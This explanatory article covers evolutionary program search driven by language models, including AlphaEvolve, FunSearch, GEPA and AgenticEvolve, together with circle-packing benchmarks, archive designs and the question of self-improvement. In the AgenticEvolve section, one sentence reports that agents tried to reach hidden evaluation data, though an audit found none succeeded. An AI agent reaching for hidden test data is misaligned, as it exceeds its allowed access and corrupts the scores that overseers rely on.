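# Evolutionary program search with foundation models as a route to self-improving AI

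## Evolving programs, with and without a language model

Evolutionary search is a family of methods that look for good solutions by trial and selection. The search keeps a set of candidates, called the population, and repeatedly makes altered copies, scores them, and builds the next population mainly from the high scorers. The altering step, called variation, includes mutation, which changes one candidate, and crossover, which combines parts of two. A fixed rule gives each candidate a numerical score, called its fitness. Selection is usually random, with better candidates more likely to become parents. Weaker ones keep some chance because a search that breeds only from its current best candidate soon fills up with near-copies of it and gets stuck.

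The candidates in an evolutionary search can be wing shapes, timetables or computer programs. Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models for the variation step when evolving programs. The model reads an existing program and writes a new version of it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, has found new results in mathematics and sped up part of the process that trains Google's own models. This speedup is why people discuss the method as a route to AI that improves itself.

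### Fogel, Koza and the trouble with random edits

"Evolutionary programming" in the broad sense is any evolutionary search whose candidates are programs, which includes AlphaEvolve and similar systems. The term also has a narrower meaning, the method that Lawrence Fogel began using in the United States in 1960. Fogel evolved finite-state machines, simple devices that step between a fixed number of states as they read symbols, and selected them for how well they predicted. He created new machines by mutation alone, without crossing two parents.

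Genetic programming is the older name for much of that broad field. Others had evolved small programs earlier, but John Koza patented a version in 1988 and established the subject with a series of books that began in 1992. Koza's programs are trees. The expression (a + b) × c, for instance, has the multiplication at the top, with c on one branch and the sum on the other. Crossover swaps a branch between two parents, and mutation replaces a branch with a random one. Any branch can take the place of any other, so the child is always syntactically valid. By 2010 Koza could list 77 results that matched or beat human work. But the method was wasteful, because a single run often settled on a mediocre program and a very good result usually took dozens or hundreds of runs.

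A random edit can leave a program grammatical without making it useful. Take a line of code that computes the gap between two circles as the distance between their centres minus the sum of their radii. A random edit might turn the minus into a plus, or replace a radius with an unrelated variable. The program would still run, but its result would be wrong. Larger improvements are even harder to find. Suppose a useful change needs ten particular symbols in a row, and each could be any of a hundred. Random editing would find it once in 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, tries. Evolution can beat such odds if every partial step raises the score, because selection keeps each step while the search looks for the next. But writing half of a function call doesn't raise the score.

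Practitioners responded by designing better variation operators by hand. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in the white paper that introduced *AlphaEvolve*, write that such operators are hard to design and may miss important properties of the problem. A pretrained language model replaces them. Because it was trained on an enormous amount of human code, its edits tend to be complete and to run, and it can change forty lines consistently in a single edit. It may also assign high probability to a ten-symbol change that random mutation would almost never find.

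The model also contributes knowledge about the problem itself. *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, a blog post by an academic in evolutionary computing, identifies this as the model's main contribution. The post otherwise plays down AlphaEvolve's novelty, arguing that it is close to a genetic programming system that uses a language model to edit programs, and that people had built such systems before.

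A language model on its own has the opposite weakness. It writes fluent code, but some of it is wrong, and its first ideas lean towards what people have already done. Evolutionary search adds a test that rejects programs that don't work, however plausible they look, and stores the survivors, which give the model a better starting point than it would have come up with unprompted. The blog post credits this repeated process with taking the model somewhat beyond existing human solutions. It describes how far this can go as an open question, and suggests that random mutation will probably still be needed to go much further. The post offers no measurements, so this is only an expert's interpretation of how the parts fit together.

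"Combinatorial" in the phrase "combinatorial route to self-improving AI" means that the route combines existing techniques (pretrained models, automatic testing and evolutionary search) rather than depending on a new kind of AI. The combination therefore improves as its parts improve. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with a better underlying model, with no change to the search.

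### The loop in six lines

Stripped of its engineering, the cycle at the centre of AlphaEvolve fits in six lines of pseudocode. This version follows the one in the white paper, with plainer names:

```
parent, examples = archive.sample()
prompt  = build_prompt(parent, examples)
change  = model.generate(prompt)
child   = apply(change, parent)
scores  = evaluator.run(child)
archive.add(child, scores)
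```

The archive stores every scored program worth keeping. The first line draws a parent, which is the program to improve, and a few other programs to serve as examples. The second line builds a prompt from their code, their scores and some instructions. The model proposes a change, typically an edit to a few passages, and the fourth line applies it to produce the child. The evaluator is an ordinary program that runs the child and returns one or more numeric scores. The child then goes into the archive, where a later round may draw it as a parent.

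Before the loop can start, a person has to supply a first program (which may be very crude), the evaluator, and markers showing which parts of the code the model may change. These choices determine the search space, meaning the set of programs the search can reach, and what counts as better. The method can't be used on problems that no automatic procedure can score.

The language model in the third line is frozen, which means that its weights (the numbers learned in training) don't change during a run. Everything the system learns during the run is stored in the archive.

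### Twenty-six circles in a square

One small geometry problem has become the standard exercise for these systems. The task is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size. If circle *i* has its centre at $(x_i, y_i)$ and radius $r_i$, the problem reads:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_i \le \min(x_i,\, y_i,\, 1-x_i,\, 1-y_i), \quad r_i + r_j \le d_{ij}$$

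Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of circles *i* and *j*. The first condition keeps each circle inside the square, and the second prevents overlap in each of the 325 pairs. A solution is 78 numbers, and the evaluator is a few lines of code that check the conditions and add up the radii, which takes almost no time. Finding the best 78 numbers is hard because many arrangements fall short of the best even though no small adjustment improves them.

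A simple packing worked out by hand gives a baseline score of about 2.541. It starts with a five-by-five grid of equal circles, each of radius 0.1, whose radii sum to 2.5. A 26th circle, of radius about 0.041, fits in the gap between any four neighbours. The best known value before AlphaEvolve was 2.634.

The announcement of *OpenEvolve* (2025), an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, includes code from several stages of one run on this task. The starting program put a circle in the middle with two rings around it, and scored about 1.87. The printed fragment sets only 25 centres and places some of them outside the square, so the rest of the program presumably fixed these problems. By generation 10, the program packed six smaller circles tightly around a central one and scored 2.18. By generation 100, it had replaced the rings with staggered rows and scored 2.32, still well below the pencil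 grid's score.

Then the score jumped to 2.634. Earlier programs had specified where the circles go, but the winning program searched for a packing. It stated the two conditions above as constraints and passed them to a standard numerical optimizer from SciPy, a widely used Python library, which adjusted all the positions and radii together. Novikov and colleagues describe the same choice between the two kinds of program in AlphaEvolve. They hypothesize that programs that construct an answer directly suit problems with highly symmetric solutions, and that search programs suit problems with irregular ones.

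Before this jump, the score had reached a plateau, and the developer restarted the evolution with a larger population, a lower preference for the current best programs, and new instructions that suggested optimization techniques to the model. The announcement says the system discovered the power of mathematical optimization, which gives it too much credit, since the developer suggested the approach and the model wrote the working code. Such hints are common. The prompt that *Helix* (2026) uses for the same task describes the model as an expert in circle packing, includes AlphaEvolve's score of 2.635, and states that the best arrangements often mix circles of different sizes.

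People can also reduce what the search must find by solving part of the problem with ordinary mathematics. In a variant from *ExpEvolve* (2026), the evolving program proposes only the 26 centres. Once the centres are fixed, every condition is linear in the radii, so a standard solver can compute the best radii exactly. The search then has to find 52 numbers instead of 78.

AlphaEvolve raised the record to 2.63586. *ShinkaEvolve*, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, then beat that record using only 150 samples from language models (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025). The program it evolved starts from a spiral of circles, with some placed at corners and edges. It then alternates between a numerical optimizer and random changes that help it escape local optima. The system's entry to the Humies (2026), annual awards for evolutionary computing that competes with human work, reports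 a score of 2.63598, which is 0.00012 higher than AlphaEvolve's.

Because the margins are so thin, it matters how strictly the evaluator checks for overlaps. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that AlphaEvolve's checker allows no overlap, while ShinkaEvolve's allows a slack of 10⁻⁷ and OpenEvolve's allows 10⁻⁶. The slack does not account for ShinkaEvolve's lead, though. Shrinking every radius by 10⁻⁷ turns any packing that passes its looser test into one that passes the strict test, and this lowers the sum of the radii by at most 26 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.0000026, about a fiftieth of the margin. The record therefore stands, but it is an improvement of less than a hundredth of one percent. The task is more useful for comparing search systems than for showing what they can discover.

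### From FunSearch to a cloud product

Using a language model to mutate programs predates AlphaEvolve by about three years. In 2022, *Evolution through Large Models*, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, used this method to evolve programs that control simulated robots. In December 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* introduced FunSearch and reported new results on open mathematical problems. FunSearch kept most of the program fixed, as a hand-written skeleton, and evolved a single function inside it. For one problem, the skeleton built up a set of vectors one at a time, and the evolving function only decided which vector to try next. FunSearch's developers found that this helped, since the model did not have to rewrite routine code and had fewer chances to break the program.

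AlphaEvolve came out in May 2025 and loosened nearly all of those restrictions. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate one program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
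| Metrics | One | Several at once |

The rows depend on one another. FunSearch used a small, fast model that wrote mostly poor programs, so it had to generate on the order of a million of them. Testing that many is practical only when each test is quick. If each test took the full 20 minutes, a million would take about 330,000 processor-hours, or about three months on the 150 evaluators that FunSearch typically ran in parallel.

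AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours testing each one. At that rate, a few thousand tests would again take several hundred thousand hours, and on more expensive hardware. Needing fewer samples lets the search take on problems where a single test is slow, such as training a small neural network and measuring how well it does, but at these upper limits it does not make the whole search cheaper.

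AlphaEvolve's developers made the comparison themselves, and it cannot show which change mattered most because the model, the prompts and the scope of the edits all changed together. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, while AlphaEvolve gains from stronger ones. This matters for self-improvement because a loop that works better with a better model could, in principle, benefit from helping to build one.

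Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, and others built their own versions. OpenEvolve appeared on 20 May 2025, four days after the date on the AlphaEvolve white paper. ShinkaEvolve followed in September under a licence that permits commercial use. Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026, as Beyer announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (2026).

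*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes a service for which customers supply the usual seed program and an evaluator, which runs on their own machines. The payments company Klarna reports that it tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks and doubled the throughput of one of its largest machine-learning training pipelines. The retailer Coolblue reports that it cut the error of its demand forecasts by more than 5% in about 200 rounds. These are customers' statements in a product launch, which doesn't compare the results with what the companies' own engineers might have achieved in the same time. They do show that the method is in use outside the laboratory, and that a few hundred or a few thousand evaluations can be enough to improve commercial code.

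### What the loop can change

Kohli and Vahdat write of bringing "the power of self-improving algorithms" to more real-world challenges in a Google publicity piece, *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*. The phrase blurs the important distinction between a system improving other programs and a system improving itself. When AlphaEvolve improves a warehouse routing program, the program has not improved itself, and AlphaEvolve is no better at its job afterwards. In a sense strict enough to be useful, a system is self-improving if it changes itself in ways that raise its own performance. Whether a given loop qualifies depends on what it changes, and there are four main possibilities.

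Most published results are solutions to problems outside the search system, such as packings, matrix-multiplication schemes and delivery routes. None of these is self-improvement, because the model and the code around it do not change. The archive gets better at the task during a run, but the next task begins from a new seed program.

The loop can also work on the infrastructure that AI runs on, including chips, scheduling software, and the low-level code that trains and serves models. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and one of its discoveries cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This counts as self-improvement only if "the system" includes the data centres and the training process as well as the model and its search code. Even then, the self-improvement is weak, because faster training gives the same model sooner, or a slightly better one for the same money. Novikov and colleagues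 call the gains moderate and say the feedback cycle takes months.

A third target is the scaffold, the code that turns a language model into an agent by supplying its prompts, tools, memory and workflow. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to evolve a scaffold for problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. In the best design, the model wrote three solutions in different styles, criticised each one and then merged them, using seven calls per problem. The agent improved without any change to the model's weights. This was not self-improvement, because ShinkaEvolve redesigned a different agent's scaffold and left its own unchanged. Later systems do revise their own code, and they take some of their inspiration from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.

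Finally, a loop can change the model's weights directly, by training the model on what the search finds, or indirectly, by improving the recipe for training future models. Lange and colleagues did a little of the latter when they evolved a new loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) for models built from many specialised sub-networks. Training the model that proposes the changes is self-improvement by any definition, but improving the recipe for another model is ordinary research with an automated assistant, unless that model later takes over proposing the changes.

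Recursive self-improvement also requires each change to make the system better at producing the next one. An agent that rewrites its scaffold and gets better at contest mathematics has improved itself, but it may be no better at rewriting scaffolds. In 1987, Schmidhuber proposed using genetic programming to evolve genetic programming itself, so that mutation and crossover would also be subject to selection. In Koza's systems, those operators were short pieces of code that a search could in principle rewrite overnight. In AlphaEvolve, the operator is a language model together with its prompt. The prompt is easy to rewrite, and AlphaEvolve already evolves parts of it, but the model took months to train.

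## The language model as the source of new program versions

### From prompt to child program

Novikov and colleagues illustrate one round of the loop with a program that trains a neural network to classify images.

The prompt begins with an instruction to act as an expert programmer. It then shows earlier programs that did well, each with its code and scores, including a plain network with an accuracy of 79.6%. The parent program follows. It uses three residual blocks (a standard component of image classifiers) and reaches 86.2%. Because the prompt shows both programs, the model can relate differences in their code to differences in their scores. The prompt ends with rules for writing edits and a request for a new idea.

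Users can add equations, research papers or output from the evaluator to AlphaEvolve's prompt. AlphaEvolve can also fill slots in the prompt with randomly chosen wordings that people have written, so that the prompt varies between calls. Extra guidance can slow the search, however. In *X-evolve*, Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave the model a hint about which entries of a vector to compare, which sped up the search on one combinatorial problem but slowed it on another.

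In the image example, the model's answer begins with a short explanation: the network is too small, and a larger one will need something to stop it from memorizing its training data. Two edits follow. One raises the number of residual blocks from three to six. The other, trimmed here to the line that changes, replaces the training algorithm:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return optax.adam(learning_rate)
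=======
    return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Adam is a common method for adjusting a network's weights. AdamW is a variant that also pulls the weights towards zero to discourage memorizing, so the two edits belong together. The white paper presents them as an illustration and gives no score for the resulting child program.

A short routine applies each edit by finding the exact text of the upper half in the parent and replacing it with the lower half. The model can change a program of several hundred lines by writing only a few, and it cannot accidentally damage code that it leaves out of its answer. But it has to copy the old text exactly. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in OpenEvolve, an answer without a valid edit uses up a model call and yields nothing to test. For short programs, AlphaEvolve can ask for a complete rewrite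 instead.

A search can send different calls to different models. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which quickly produces many candidates, alongside the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally produces better ones. Mixing models doesn't always help. On one graph problem, Zhai and colleagues needed an average of 1,488 calls with one model and 2,049 with another to match the best known result, but 2,424 when they chose between the two at random for each call. These averages are very rough, because each setting had only three runs and the mixed runs ranged from 722 to 4,055 calls. The same experiments showed no clear benefit from larger models, as long as the model followed instructions reliably. AlphaEvolve did gain from stronger models, but on a different task with longer programs.

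### The code model as mutation operator

Asking a model for an edit rather than a whole program goes back to *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022). The paper used a "diff model", a language model trained on changes programmers made to files on GitHub. The model learned to predict each change from the old file and the commit message, a short note by the programmer saying what the change was for. A new message could therefore serve as an instruction. In the robot experiments, the search chose at random among three messages, such as "Small change to make_walker function."

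To compare this operator with random mutation, Lehman and colleagues introduced bugs into a correct four-line function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after dividing the sum by two. They created up to four bugs by misnaming variables one at a time, and a fifth by changing the two to a three. Each operator then had one step to repair all the bugs.

Random mutation's chance of success fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The diff model, which had only 300 million parameters, could still repair all five. Its success rate fell noticeably only at the fifth bug, which was of a different kind. A model trained on a lot of code can rename four variables consistently as a single change, whereas random mutation must happen to get each of the four right independently.

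Lehman and colleagues gave random mutation an advantage in this comparison by restricting it to the type of edit that the repairs required and tuning its rate by hand. The model had advantages too, because it could read a comment saying what the function should do and received the instruction "Fixed bugs." Repairing a familiar function is also easier than improving a program when nobody knows what the better version looks like. The experiment is good evidence that a model can make several coordinated changes at once, but it doesn't measure how often those changes lead to a discovery.

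The main experiment came closer to answering that question. Starting from simple hand-written seed programs, the search generated hundreds of thousands of working programs for walking robots in Sodarace, a two-dimensional simulation that the model had not seen in training.

*Language Model Crossover* (2023) created new programs by putting several existing ones in the prompt and having the model write a similar one. In the same simulated world, a model with six billion parameters produced valid robots about 30% of the time, and more examples generally helped. AlphaEvolve's prompt combines the two approaches by instructing the model to change one program and including several others as examples.

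### Written reflection on failures

A score contains little information about what went wrong. A program that doesn't compile and a program that gives a wrong answer may both score zero, even though the compiler's error message identifies the faulty line. GEPA, a system that evolves prompts, uses text like this error message as feedback. AlphaEvolve can also evolve its own prompts. The model suggests instructions, and a separate database stores them. But in GEPA the prompts are the candidates, and the goal is a better AI system for some task, such as answering questions that require several searches.

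In each cycle, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs a candidate on a few tasks and records its reasoning, its outputs and any text from the evaluator. A language model reads this record and the current prompt, works out which instructions caused the failures, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to the pool of candidates.

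One prompt began as a single line asking for a search query. The evolved version was more than a page long and included lessons from particular failures. One lesson was that if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

GEPA usually chooses the next prompt to revise from those that are best on at least one task, which preserves unusual but useful prompts. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, this raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt overall.

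Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9, and GRPO raised it to 48.9. GEPA used about 3,900 trial runs per benchmark on average, while GRPO used 24,000. GRPO scored higher on the AIME mathematics contest, with 38% to GEPA's 32%. A plausible reason is that written instructions help a model more with understanding what a task requires than with solving hard mathematics.

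GEPA also improved code in early tests. An agent based on GPT-4o wrote low-level routines for an AMD chip that used, on average, 4.25% of the chip's capacity for vector operations. GEPA raised this to 30.52%. Some of the gain probably came from the feedback, which included passages from technical manuals that matched the errors. Giving the agent the manuals without GEPA raised the figure to 16.33%, so the manuals alone are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

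### Evolving families of programs and operators

Much of a model's work in program evolution is making choices that a simpler search could make. For example, it is much easier to test whether a weight in a formula should be 0.5 or 0.7 than to deduce it. X-evolve therefore prompts the model to mark such choices and list several options for each. A single model call can then produce a program with three marked places and three options at each, which represents 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 programs.

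A conventional search then tries random combinations of the options in this family. It gives each option the best score of any program that contained it, and chooses high-scoring options more often in later rounds. When the scores stop rising, it discards the options that no top program used and stores the reduced family for the model to build on. Late in one run, a single answer contained 31 choices with three options each, which allow 3³¹ (about 600 trillion) combinations.

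Zhai and colleagues tested the idea on the problem of finding a large set of points, no two of them adjacent, in a graph with 13⁵ points. With marked choices, the search reached a high score in fewer than 11 model calls, compared with more than 2,854 without them. But the number of programs tested barely fell, and the best results came only after hundreds of thousands of evaluations. X-evolve therefore saves money when testing a program takes little compute, as in much of combinatorics. Reducing model calls makes little difference when each test requires training a neural network.

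X-evolve also raised the known lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2202 to 2.2203. A cap set is a collection of points, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line (counting modulo 3). The size of the largest one grows roughly like $C^n$ with the dimension $n$, where $C$ is the growth rate.

Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, argue that writing a complete optimizer for a difficult problem is too much to ask of a model in one answer, so their model writes three functions instead. One generates a starting solution, one improves a given solution, and one disturbs a solution by a chosen amount. A fixed outer procedure, known as basin-hopping, uses these functions to improve several starting solutions, keep the best, and then repeatedly disturb and improve it, rejecting any result that is worse.

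They tried this on the second autocorrelation inequality. The task is to find a non-negative function $f$ whose convolution with itself, $g(t) = \int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx$, makes this ratio as large as possible:

$$C(f) = \frac{\int g(t)^2\,dt}{\max g \cdot \int g(t)\,dt}$$

The ratio can't exceed 1, and it would equal 1 if $g$ were a flat block. Every $f$ gives a lower bound on the constant in the inequality. AlphaEvolve had reached 0.96102 with an irregular function made of 50,000 steps.

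The program that ImprovEvolve evolved reached 0.9512, which is worse than AlphaEvolve's result but slightly better than the 0.9478 that a conventional program-evolution system reached under matched conditions. To set the new record of 0.96258, the program also needed edits by a human expert, which let it work with up to 1.6 million steps, and AlphaEvolve's solution as a starting point. The evolved operator made the record possible because it could accept another system's solution as input, but the record did not come from an autonomous search.

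The unaided system beat AlphaEvolve at packing 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger one, with a side length of 3.9245 against 3.9301. The same program set records for some other numbers of hexagons. Kravatskiy and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to tune the hexagon program in place of the human expert. Its edits sounded reasonable but made the packing worse, with a side length of 3.9270.

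### Agents that experiment before they propose

In all these systems, the model writes its proposal without running anything. AgenticEvolve, published in October 2026, lets the model try code first, as a human programmer normally would. The search consists of three "islands", separate populations that occasionally exchange programs. A language model agent runs each island in a single conversation that lasts the whole search. The agent can write and run up to ten experiments before submitting a program for scoring.

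Peng and colleagues compared the system with OpenEvolve and with an otherwise identical version in which the agents could not experiment. One task was online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and the program must immediately choose a bin for each. The agents knew the distribution of item sizes but could not see the test sequences. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum (lower is better), averaged over five runs, with the cost of model calls per run in brackets.

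| Model | AgenticEvolve | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42 ($1.08) | 5.54 ($0.42) | 5.74 ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46 ($4.48) | 6.30 ($0.56) | 5.54 ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70 ($3.69) | 5.98 ($0.34) | 6.13 ($1.10) |

AgenticEvolve also had the best average with every model on a factory-scheduling task, and its advantage held on fresh test cases for both tasks. The version without experiments kept the long conversation and access to every stored program, but its results never differed significantly from OpenEvolve's. The experiments therefore seem to account for most of the gain, though with only five runs per setting, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit from the conversation.

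One agent's experiments informed its first submission. Items were between 20 and 100 units in size, and each bin held 150. The agent simulated 400 sequences under Best Fit, the standard rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. It found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with fewer than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then estimated $U(L)$, the amount of space that would typically remain unused at the end in a bin with $L$ units free.

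Putting an item of size $s$ in a bin with $L$ units free changes the expected waste from $U(L)$ to $U(L-s)$, so the agent wrote a rule that picks the bin where expected waste falls most or rises least. Suppose an item of size 30 could go into a bin with 45 units free or one with 80. Best Fit chooses the bin with 45, leaving 15 units that are certain to go to waste. By the agent's estimates, the emptier bin is the better choice. After some tuning on simulated sequences, the rule cut the excess on the hidden test from 6.55% to 5.39% in one submission.

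AgenticEvolve usually reached OpenEvolve's final quality within 20 formal evaluations, but that count leaves out the agent's private experiments. Cost is a fairer measure, and by that measure the results are mixed. At equal cost, AgenticEvolve beat the cheaper version without experiments on bin packing with all three models. On scheduling, the version without experiments led early, and with two of the models AgenticEvolve caught up only after spending more than that version's complete run cost. Nobody has yet tested whether the version without experiments would match AgenticEvolve if it could spend as much. The private experiments also depend on a cheap simulation or usable data, which many engineering problems lack.

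On 12 equation-discovery problems where the agents could analyse the training data directly, AgenticEvolve recovered the correct structure of 11 equations, and the version without experiments recovered six. This comparison used only one run per problem. The ability to run code also created a security problem. Agents in the final runs tried to reach hidden data, although an audit found that none succeeded.

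### Proposals that resemble one another

The knowledge that helps a model make sensible edits also biases it towards familiar forms. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured this bias by removing selection. They had a model mutate a small program, then mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid program regardless of what it did. Because no score favoured one program over another, any narrowing in the range of programs had to come from the way the model made changes.

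The programs steered an agent around a grid and were written in a tiny language with commands such as "turn left" and tests such as "is there a wall ahead?" Gurkan and colleagues counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons, meaning the program's structure with the commands and tests blanked out. They ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. They ran another 150 with the random branch replacement of classical genetic programming.

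A typical random chain visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons. The median chain with the language model visited about 10 skeletons, and 87% of these chains visited fewer than 20. Most of the model's changes swapped one command or direction for another inside a structure it had already used. Some chains eventually alternated between the same two programs.

The wording of the request made a large difference. A request for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons, close to the random operator, while a request for "a small mutation" led to 52 programs and only 1.7 skeletons. The second result partly reflects the instruction itself, but wordings with nearly the same meaning could also produce very different results. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced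 up to 301, counting the starting program. The model comparisons had no repeat runs.

The experiment probably overstates the problem for a full search system. The model saw only the current program, so it had no record of the versions it had already written, whereas AlphaEvolve's prompt includes other programs and their scores. Gurkan and colleagues also measured how much the programs varied in form, not whether the variation was useful, and random mutation produces a great deal of useless variation. It is still unclear whether the effect is as strong in an ordinary programming language.

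Attempts to broaden the proposals have had modest success. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) examines searches for molecules whose candidates vary in detail but keep relying on the same underlying idea. Adding proposals that ignored the parent raised the mean best score only from 4.028 to 4.048, and adding web search raised it to 4.108. Using two models together gave 4.165, and a system that combined several models with reinforcement learning gave 4.288. The final molecules still clustered around a few core structures, and the gains varied from run to run. The changes were in place from the start, so the tests don't show whether making them later would help a search that was already stuck.

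Other designs intervene when a model proposes a new program. *EvoPINN* (2026) assigns each parallel model call a different aspect of the program to work on. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) makes common types of proposal less likely to be chosen and drops edits that closely resemble ones already accepted. *DEI* (2026) argues for using different models, on the grounds that all calls to one model draw on the same learned tendencies.

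A search can also abandon a line of development that has stalled. *PACEvolve* (2026) does this by backtracking, and X-evolve by restarting. Zhai and colleagues ran four parallel searches for a large cap set in eight dimensions and periodically restarted the two with the lowest scores. Three of five such runs reached the best known size of 512, while none of five runs without restarts did. If restarting made no difference, all three successes would still occur in the runs with restarts about one time in twelve, so this evidence is encouraging but weak. Most systems rely more heavily on the archive to maintain a variety of programs.

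## The archive of past programs and the choice of parents

### When the best program is a bad parent

A search can easily get stuck on the hand-made packing of 26 circles, which scores 2.541. Other circles or the walls hem in every circle, so none can move or grow unless others change too. A better packing needs a different layout, and its first rough version will probably score below 2.541. A search that always works from its current best program would pass over that rough version and keep making small changes to the hand-made grid.

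A search can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain that on deceptive problems a search has to pass through worse solutions to reach better ones. Lange and colleagues found this when they tested ShinkaEvolve on circle packing. When they always chose the best program as the parent, results improved quickly and then plateaued, but when weaker programs also had a chance of being chosen, results kept improving. Always editing the initial program gave the worst results.

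An archive keeps weaker programs available in case their descendants perform better. Its designer has to decide which programs stay and how often each one becomes a parent.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's method, MAP-Elites, keeps the best solution of each kind. The user chooses a few features that distinguish solutions, such as the height and weight of a robot, and divides each into ranges. The ranges form a grid, and the search fills it as follows:

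1. Generate some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best in each cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of the solution in it.
3. Measure the copy's score and features, which determine its cell.
4. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2.

A slow, heavy robot stays in the archive until the search finds a faster one of similar height and weight. Its descendants may be lighter and belong in other cells of the grid, so improving one kind of robot can help improve another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which one search over the whole grid found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

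For programs, the features are often simple properties of the code. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses a program's length and its edit distance from the rest of the population, which is how much text would have to change to turn one program into another. A short, unusual program that scores 2.3 could therefore stay in the archive while a long, conventional one that scores 2.5 is replaced by a program in the same cell that scores 2.54. These features are crude, since two programs that use different algorithms can still compete for the same cell. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) lets users define features that describe what a program does, such as how it spends its running time.

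### Islands

The other standard design divides the population into islands that evolve separately. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes how FunSearch did this:

1. Each island starts with a copy of the same initial program.
2. For each prompt, the system picks an island at random and draws two programs from it. The new program joins the same island.
3. Every four hours, the system compares the islands by their best programs and empties the worse half.
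4. Each emptied island restarts from one program, the best on a randomly chosen surviving island.

A single population can reach a point where few of its programs lead to better ones. Separate islands give the search several chances to avoid this, and the resets move effort from failed attempts to promising ones. The resets also make the islands more closely related, because a restarted island descends from another island's best program. Even with this design, only four of the 140 FunSearch runs that searched directly in eight dimensions found a cap set of size 512, the largest known.

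Many later systems occasionally exchange programs between islands instead of wiping islands. ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve never send out an island's best program, which keeps the islands from all converging on it.

OpenEvolve combines the two designs by giving each island its own grid. A new program normally joins its parent's island and competes for a cell there. OpenEvolve also keeps a separate list of the top programs across all islands, which it uses in rounds that refine strong candidates. AlphaEvolve's archive also draws on both designs, but *ThetaEvolve* notes that AlphaEvolve's developers give no further details.

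### Choosing parents by score

Score-weighted sampling favours good programs without excluding the others. If program *i* has score $s_i$, its chance of selection is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

The number $T$, called the temperature, sets how much a difference in score matters. Suppose an archive holds three programs with scores of 500, 505 and 512. The last column shows a different rule, which makes the chance proportional to 1 divided by the program's rank:

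| Score | T = 5 | T = 20 | By rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 24% | 18% |
| 505 | 18% | 31% | 27% |
| 512 | 75% | 44% | 55% |

At a temperature of 5, the search mostly exploits, choosing the best program as the parent three times out of four. At 20 it explores more, and the weakest program becomes the parent about a quarter of the time. At a temperature near zero, the search would always try to improve its best program.

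FunSearch doesn't keep the temperature fixed. On an island with $n$ programs, it uses

$$T = T_0\left(1 - \frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right)$$

The temperature starts at $T_0$, falls as the island gains programs, and returns to $T_0$ after every $N$ programs, so the search alternates between exploring and exploiting. FunSearch also applies the formula to groups of programs, not single programs. A group contains all programs with identical scores on every test input, so an idea isn't chosen more often just because the island holds many copies of it. Within the chosen group, shorter programs are more likely to become parents.

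The right temperature depends on the scale of the scores. At $T = 5$, circle packings that score 2.50, 2.54 and 2.63 would each have about a one-in-three chance of being chosen, so the scores would barely affect the choice. Sampling by rank avoids this problem, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. Assumpção and colleagues use it when CodeEvolve is refining good programs.

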